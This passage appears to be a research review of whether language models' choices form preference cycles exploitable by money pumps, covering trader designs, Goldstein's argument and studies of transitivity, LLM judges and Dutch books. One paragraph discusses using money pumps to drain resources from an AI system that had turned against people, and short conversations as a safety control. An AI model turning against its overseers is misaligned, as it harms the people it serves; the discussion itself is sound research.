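With one offer left, the agent accepts and moves one step round the cycle. With two left and A in hand, it will end with C if it accepts and B if it refuses. It prefers C to B, so it accepts. With three left and A in hand, it will end with A if it accepts and C if it refuses. It prefers A to C, so it accepts. The agent therefore pays three fees and ends with the item it started with, even though it foresees its later choices.

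A different design makes the agent pay at the start. The agent owns A and can pay a small fee to keep it and end all dealings. If it doesn't pay, the trader will offer it C for A and, if it refuses, B for A. It would accept the second offer because it prefers B to A. Refusing C would therefore leave it with B, so it would accept C, which it prefers to B. Since not paying leads to C and the agent prefers A to C, it pays the fee, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

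A tester can use both designs on a model that stops trading in the ordinary series. If the model pays when given the persistent trader's full schedule, it probably avoided the first loss through foresight rather than transitive preferences. If it still refuses, the result is less clear, because the model may not have reasoned backwards correctly. Foresight is an unlikely explanation for refusals in fresh conversations, where nothing indicates that another offer will follow.

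The tester should also give the model all the relevant facts about the items. Otherwise the model might lose because it lacks information, which can happen to an agent with any preferences. Rabinowicz describes the trader in such arguments as someone who knows no more than the agent does.

### Other ways to avoid or explain the loss

An agent might also avoid the pump by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this defence, arguing that its problems become apparent once it is spelled out in detail. Goldstein suggests that a language model might behave like a resolute chooser within a single conversation. After picking A over B and B over C, it might pick A over C, even though it would pick C over A if asked separately. It isn't clear whether such a model has consistent preferences or cyclic ones that its earlier choices override.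 A tester can find out how much those earlier choices matter by removing them partway through the series. If the model then completes the cycle, the earlier choices were preventing it from doing so.

Another objection is that an agent may value the series of trades and not only the item it ends up with. People can rationally pay for a round trip on a ferry, and a model that enjoyed trading or valued variety might likewise have a reason to pay for the loop. A general taste for trading would make the model pay in the control loops too. The tester can also ask the model to choose directly between the two end states, A and $100 or A and $99.60. If it picks the larger amount but keeps trading round the loop, the items and money alone don't explain its trades.

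A more thorough version of this objection redescribes the items. The model's preference may be for "C in exchange for B" rather than for C itself. The three preferences then concern different things and no longer form a cycle. One can defend any pattern of choices this way, so the redescription needs independent support, such as some feature of the exchange that would make C more valuable to someone who had just given up B. The user who receives the final item and balance is worse off in either case.

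A model may prefer B to A but not by enough to pay $1 for it, so refusing at that price doesn't show that it lacks the preference. It may also ignore a one-cent fee. A model that is nearly indifferent between the items could then go round the loop without having cyclic preferences, but it would also go round the reverse loop. The tester should therefore run the controls at every fee level.

### The nearest experiments

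An early experiment asked models about their preference cycles instead of offering them trades. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Dominion, a card game in which players build decks by acquiring cards. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards and, for every pair in a set, asked each model which card it would rather have. They turned the answers into a graph, listed the cycles and asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle.

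GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5 Turbo and chose to remove the cycle every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did not always do so. Each of the three phrasings of the question had a version about keeping the cycle and a version about removing it, so a habit of answering yes can't explain GPT-4's choices. Ignorance of the game probably doesn't explain the cycles, because in four comparisons where one card was strictly better, GPT-4 was right in all 400 trials and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 389.

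The experiment counted cycles at a temperature of zero, so very slight preferences or a few unusual answers could account for many of them. More importantly, a model that answers that it would remove a cycle may still accept the trades, particularly if nobody points the cycle out. Given GPT-4's answers, the tester could also run a version of the trading test that shows the model its cycle before making any offers.

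Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper came closer to trading in 2025 by constructing money pumps against language models. Andrews reports that they also constructed Dutch books and reduced the inconsistencies by post-processing the models' outputs, but doesn't report any completed trading cycles or losses. Andrews's account supports the claim that models' answers can be exploitable in principle, but it isn't enough to estimate how much a trader could extract.

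Other evidence suggests that a model's choices may not predict its behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would write better when success led to an outcome they preferred. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species, and political policies. They then fitted a score to each outcome. On average, the scores correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fit, so the models' preferences were very consistent by this standard.

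The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese text into English. Each prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better without knowing the outcomes.

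The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties. The last column counts the combinations of model and task with a significant improvement.

| Comparison | First version preferred | Significant improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Explicit call for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
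| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The first result came from 8,400 pairs of texts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was small. The calls for effort show that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. Generally harmful outcomes also had some influence. The judges preferred text written for a harmful cause over text written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time.

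Accepting a swap resembles choosing between two outcomes much more than writing a better essay does. Zhou and Ackerman cite work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Their result therefore doesn't show that a model with cyclic choices would refuse to pay, but it does show that even a very regular pattern of choices may not affect what a model does in another setting, so the tester has to make the offers.

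### Goldstein's argument

If Goldstein is right, a language model's preferences over actions must be intransitive, and the trading test should succeed on every model if the tester looks in enough places. The argument has three premises. First, the model generates text using its probabilities for the next word, either by always picking the most likely word or by sampling from those probabilities. Second, an ideally rational model's probabilities are semantically coherent, that is, they reflect the meaning of the text consistently across prompts. The probability of answering "A" when asked to choose between A and B must then equal the total probability of all rankings that put A above B. Third, the model spreads its probability over several rankings.

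The second column of the table gives Goldstein's example. The rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 60%, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always picks the more likely answer will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Each ranking in the mixture is consistent, but the model applies this fixed rule instead of drawing a ranking at random.

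| Ranking, best to worst | Goldstein's example | An example without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 21.6% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 2.9% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 2.4% |

The third column also meets all three premises. It spreads probability over every ranking, and no ranking has more than half. But it gives A over B 73%, B over C 73% and A over C 88%, the probabilities of a Bradley–Terry chooser with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A model that picks the more likely answer will therefore always follow the ranking A, B, C. So uncertainty about rankings does not guarantee a cycle. The probabilities have to be spread in a particular way, and Goldstein does not prove that language models spread them that way.

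The example also casts doubt on Goldstein's broader claim that a system built on word probabilities can't imitate choice by expected value. If a model's log-odds for each pair follow the difference in the options' values, the more likely answer is always the more valuable option. Goldstein calls this kind of chooser "Boltzmann rational" in a footnote and leaves it for future work.

Drawing answers at random makes some inconsistency much harder to avoid. If two rankings each have some probability, the model can produce a cycle by answering two questions according to one ranking and the third according to the other. But that cycle may run in either direction and may disappear the next time the tester asks. A trader can still profit by repeating offers, as with any chooser whose answers vary. This part of the argument supports the claim that language models are exploitable, but not the claim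 that their underlying preferences are cyclic.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rated answers more likely, weakens the case for the third premise. Goldstein argues that models will stay uncertain because they learn to predict varied text and because training penalizes extreme predictions. In a footnote, Goldstein sets aside reinforcement learning from human feedback as irrelevant. That is correct for the first premise, since the model still produces a probability for every possible next word. But a model trained for high ratings no longer has to match the variety of opinions in its training text, and can put nearly all its probability on one answer if training rewards that.

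The evidence on current models conflicts with the claim that cycles are guaranteed. The 12 models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* chose between portfolios almost perfectly transitively, even though they answered each question separately and with a single token. Goldstein could reply that this was only one kind of choice, made easy because two numbers described each portfolio, and that a model might be more uncertain about careers or moral dilemmas. The reply is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about all language models with a question about which topics produce cycles.

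Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on consistency. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found that models that used more reasoning tokens complied much better with the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. Andrews also cites a study of forecasts that found substantial inconsistencies even with extended reasoning. Two of the three models that Filbry and colleagues tested were reasoning models, and their probabilities still often conflicted across separate conversations. Probabilities are a harder test than rankings because several numbers must add up exactly, whereas a ranking can stay the same when the strength of a preference changes slightly. Reasoning can help a model answer one question well, but it doesn't give the model access to its answers in other conversations.

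Goldstein accepts that a model can escape exploitation if it sees its earlier answers, and the results within one conversation support this for probabilities. Goldstein also proposes that people could use money pumps to take resources away from an AI system that had turned against them. This would work best on a system that could not see its past trades, so Goldstein suggests that keeping conversations short might make models safer. A model that loses money in fresh conversations but stops losing it in a continuous one would fit that suggestion. The plan would not work on a model that refuses the trades in both.

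## What published tests of language models have found

Researchers have measured the consistency of language models' choices in several ways, and the results seem to conflict. One study found that the largest models' preferences formed cycles in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Another study, which built on the same list of outcomes, found that even the best model failed a consistency test about a fifth of the time.

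### Cycles among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the more favorable result in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 23 models which of two they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and showed each pair in both orders.

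Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection, then favored pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted scores and few comparisons so far. To measure transitivity, they drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models' scores on a general knowledge exam rose, to below 1% for the largest models. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of these sets.

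Larger models were also more decisive, which could explain some of the trend. If a model has one consistent ranking and is asked about each pair once, its answers form a cycle in 21% of sets of three items when it picks the better item 70% of the time, but in only about 1% when it does so 99% of the time. Cycles can therefore become rarer because answers are less random, even if the ranking is no more consistent. Simulating a consistent chooser fitted to each model's answers would separate the two explanations.

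Even a low rate of cycles can leave many for a trader to find. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles. A trader needs only one that lasts, though many of the cycles might come from near-ties and disappear on a retest.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a score to each outcome, and these scores predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them or relabeled the options. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence against cycles, because fitting one score per outcome always produces a ranking without cycles, even if the model's choices contain them.

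When the models had no clear preference, they often chose an option by its position. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers argue that models do this to express indifference, because treating such pairs as 50–50 made the fitted scores predict other choices better. But averaging over the two orders would also improve predictions if the models had weak preferences masked by a strong order effect. Some of the apparent ties could therefore be weak preferences that form part of a cycle.

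### Ladders of graded statements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' choices stay consistent when one option gets slightly better or worse. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each of 146 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Each original outcome and its six variants form a ladder from tier 1 (the worst) to tier 7 (the best).

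The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to remove unclear ladders. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 picked the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven versions in the intended order. GPT-5.5 also looked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. These checks left 100 ladders, although the last one was lenient. Only nine of the original 146 ladders passed it outright, and the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results if they passed the other two checks.

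Each model compared every tier with the same 30 statements, giving ten answers for each order of the two options at a temperature of zero. This took about 420,000 answers per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each tier, so each model has 3,000 curves. A model's strict monotonicity is the share of its curves in which the win rate never falls from one tier to the next.

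### When a reversal is a cycle

Suppose one ladder describes generators of increasing quality, and the comparison statement is about receiving a kayak. A model picks a good generator over the kayak 60% of the time, but a very good generator only 40% of the time. If it also prefers the very good generator to the good one, its majority choices form a cycle. Starting with the kayak, the model would swap it for the good generator, then the very good generator, and then the kayak again.

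When the models compared two tiers directly, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. A reversal that crosses 50% is therefore very likely to create a cycle.

When a reversal stays on one side of 50%, the majority choices can still form a ranking. For example, a model might pick the good generator over the kayak 90% of the time, the very good generator over the kayak 80% of the time, and the very good generator over the good one 90% of the time. Its majority choices rank the very good generator first and the kayak last. The rates violate strong stochastic transitivity but not weak stochastic transitivity. The log-odds costs around the loop are −2.197 − 2.197 + 1.386 = −3.008, so the search would flag it, although a consistent chooser that judges some items less reliably than others could produce the same loop. Strict monotonicity counts this kind of reversal the same as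 one that crosses 50%.

### How noise and flat curves affect the score

Even a very low error rate can make a curve fail. Suppose a model prefers all seven tiers to the comparison statement but answers wrongly, at random, once in 200 times. With 20 answers per tier, it would pass on only about 55% of such curves. If it answered wrongly once in 20 times, it would pass on fewer than 2%.

Answers at a temperature of zero vary less than they would with these random errors. If a model repeats itself exactly, its 20 answers are copies of just two, one for each order of the options, so the higher tier's win rate must be 0%, 50% or 100%. A drop from 100% to 50% then means the higher tier won in one order and lost in the other. This could be an order effect on a close pair rather than a cycle.

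The measure can also overrate a model, because a flat curve gets a perfect score. A model that always picks the first option has a flat curve, with a win rate of 50% at every tier. A model that never picks the ladder's statement also has a flat curve, with a win rate of 0%.

Ajayi and colleagues therefore report two other measures. The first, how closely a steadily rising or falling curve can fit the win rates, averaged 0.93 out of 1, so most curves were close to having a consistent direction. The second tests for a rising trend, which was statistically significant in 77.2% of curves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity but the lowest share of significant trends, 58.0%. Its average curve was flat, which probably helped its monotonicity score. A consistent model can produce a flat curve, because it should reject even the best version of a minor benefit if the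 alternative is much more valuable.

### What the ladders found

The table shows strict monotonicity for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
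| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

All these scores are far above chance. A model that flipped a fair coin for each answer would pass on about 0.2% of curves.

Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, but the gains were small for Claude and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make the small models more consistent, but they did not test this.

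Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on the four ladders about life and species, but 39% on the three about personal freedom and 43% on the one about religion. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. However, with so few ladders per topic, a few badly chosen statements could account for much of the gap.

### Rational choice with and without reasoning

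Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more consistent. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied four standard axioms of rational choice in a larger share of decisions, across several model families and sizes. Two of the axioms, completeness and transitivity, concern rankings, and the other two, continuity and independence, concern gambles. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality, and they used only reasoning models in their later analyses of preferences.

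The summary score combines all four axioms, so it doesn't show how much transitivity improved. Some of the tests also gave the model an explicit goal. When the goal is to maximize winnings, a model can calculate the expected value of each gamble and pick the highest, and choices based on one number per option can't form a cycle. The reasoning models tended to choose by expected value even without being told to. Qwen3-4B switched abruptly from the safe option to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher. A model can't make this calculation when choosing between two careers or two jokes.

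The researchers also induced emotions such as fear in Qwen3, either through the prompt or by altering its internal activity. Both methods slightly lowered its consistency score, and stronger interventions lowered it more.

### Ten Llama models choosing between gambles

The 2025 study by Song and colleagues found few violations even when models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. Ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models chose between gambles from five sets of five gambles each. Three of the sets were based on Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment. The researchers wrote the chances as fractions or percentages and the prizes in three formats, and collected 60,000 choices in total.

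Each combination of model, gamble set and format was tested for both weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of consistent rankings. Of the 600 resulting Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten against a mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11. Six occurred when the prompt used percentages and dollar signs, although the other formats described essentially the same gambles.

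All 11 violations came from chat or instruct models, which have extra training to hold conversations and follow instructions. The base models, which have only learned to predict text, had none. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the models' answers more variable. But greater variability alone would make violations of the mixture test less likely, because choice rates near 50% always fit a mixture.

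The base models may therefore have passed because their preferences were weak. Before the researchers restricted answers to one token, some base models produced unusable text. In one example, Llama 3 8B chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither. So the finding that only chat and instruct models showed violations is not good evidence that the extra training makes preferences less rational.

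### Models as judges of text

Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better. The model applies a standard, such as which response better follows an instruction, and doesn't state which text it would like to have. A cycle in these judgements makes rankings unreliable, but it isn't direct evidence that the model would pay to trade one text for another.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge pairs of responses that other models had written to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. Each judge compared every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. The table shows how often preferences among three responses were intransitive, grouped by how similar the models that wrote them were in overall performance.

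| Models that wrote the responses | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements formed cycles close to 25% of the time, the rate expected from coin flips. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three judgements changed with the order of the responses, so averaging the two orders left little real preference. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent. It was least consistent when comparing similar models, as one would expect if many of its cycles came from close comparisons. But some of its cycles involved only judgements that stayed the same in both orders, so order effects don't explain all of them.

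The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions. They found no majority cycles among 20 models, but the sizes of the majorities were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo's should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. With log-odds costs, the loop through these three models totals about −0.19.

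These differences matter because many leaderboards rank models by their win rate against a single baseline. The researchers made 20 rankings, using each model as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same position in all of them. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores gave a ranking slightly closer to human preferences. With both methods corrected for response length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

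In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three language models as judges of long answers to questions, many of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They asked for each judgement three times at temperature zero and used the majority. Cycles occurred in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A judge that flipped coins would probably form cycles in more than 25% of the sets in this study, because Jahan and colleagues left out some sets of three that could not form a cycle. In their example, the judge prefers B to both A and C, so neither choice between A and C can create a cycle. If they excluded only cases like this, a coin-flipper would form cycles in a third of the remaining sets. If they also excluded cases in which B lost both comparisons, the rate would be half. Gemini's 15.3% is therefore well below chance and may not be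 directly comparable with GPT-4-Turbo's 8.5%.

A judge can have far fewer cycles than another and be only slightly more accurate. GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69.4% of the time and Gemini 68.3%, although Gemini had more than three times as many cycles. GPT-4o also had a bias toward long answers, picking the longer one in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with people. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

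### Guaranteed losses in models' probabilities

Models' probabilities can also be inconsistent in ways that a trader could exploit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast how much a stock's price would change the next day. They divided the possible changes into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, such as a small rise or any fall. They asked each question in a separate conversation and repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of stock and date.

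For example, one set of answers gave a small fall a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and either one 81.67%, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader can bet a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third of a unit against the combined event, and gain 0.0111 units whatever happens.

To find the most profitable set of bets, the researchers used linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. If p_i is the model's probability for event i, and M_ij is 1 when event i occurs under outcome j and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed profit is

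max over b of min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i),

where b_i is the stake on event i, a negative stake is a bet against the event, and the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. The result is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent. Otherwise, it equals the smallest adjustment that would fix them, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 1.11 percentage points each and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent. Bellman–Ford similarly finds either a profitable loop or a set of values that fits all the premiums.

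The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 per unit staked for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, fell in between. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

GPT-OSS 120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation was not the main cause of its inconsistency. Irrelevant details in the prompt did affect its answers. The guaranteed profit rose significantly when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning, and rose most when they said their gut feeling was about 70%. Asking about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated the inconsistency. Models in the earlier Dutch book experiments showed a similar improvement when they gave all their probabilities in one conversation.

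These losses come from inconsistent probabilities, not from a cycle of preferences. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still lose money on the bets.

### How far the methods explain the differences

The studies use different units, so their failure rates are hard to compare directly. The table adds the rate for a model that answers at random. It also includes the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues tested, where 36 of 60 sets fit a single majority ranking.

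| Study | What can fail | Failure rate | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Three outcomes | Under 1% for the largest models | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | Three responses | 4.0% to 8.5% | 25% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Three answers | 4.7% to 15.3% | 33% to 50% |
| Wasson and colleagues | Seven moral principles | 40% | 99.8% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Seven tiers against one statement | 19.9% for the best model, 40.5% on average | 99.8% |

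Larger sets of items have more chances to contain a cycle. Seven items contain 35 sets of three, so if 1% of sets of three were cycles, up to 35% of the seven-item sets could contain one. The 40% failure rate for moral choices is therefore closer to the result in *Utility Engineering* than it looks.

The same applies to the ladders. A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If falls were independent, the average pass rate of 59.5% would mean a fall at about 8% of steps, and Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate of 80.1% would mean about 4%. Only some of these falls cross 50% and create a cycle. The ladders also use versions that differ only slightly, while a random set may include outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact. These differences could explain most of the gap between the two failure rates.

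They don't fully explain the disagreement about size. Mazeika and colleagues compared many models with very different abilities, and part of their trend may reflect less random answers. Ajayi and colleagues compared three sizes within one family, too few to establish a trend, and their measure can give small models better scores for following position. But neither point explains why GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4. The ladder data could help settle the question. For each model, they contain 63,000 sets of two tiers and a comparison statement. Counting the majority cycles among these sets would give a rate much closer to the one in *Utility Engineering*, and repeating the count for each order would show how many cycles depend on position.

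The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Reasoning helped in most of the ladder tests and in the tests of rational choice, but Xu and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step increased the number of intransitive judgements, even though it reduced order effects. Their judges were older models that reasoned only because they were prompted to, whereas many newer models learn to reason during training. The task may also matter, because reasoning can reduce a gamble to one number, but a judge that reasons about each pair of texts separately may emphasize accuracy in one comparison and style in the next.

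The studies agree more closely on where cycles occur. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the models it judged were similar, and the ladders had many reversals between neighboring versions. Chance also produces the most cycles in close comparisons, so these results alone don't show that the preferences themselves are cyclic. Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence that chance is not the whole explanation. In nearly every test of seven open models, they found more inconsistency than one noisy ranking would produce.

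Few of these results cover recent models. *Utility Engineering* and the studies of judges mostly tested models from 2023 to 2025, and the ladder study's main models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, appear only in the study of probabilities. Its results show that newer models can still give inconsistent answers to separate questions, but they don't show how often these models' preferences form cycles.
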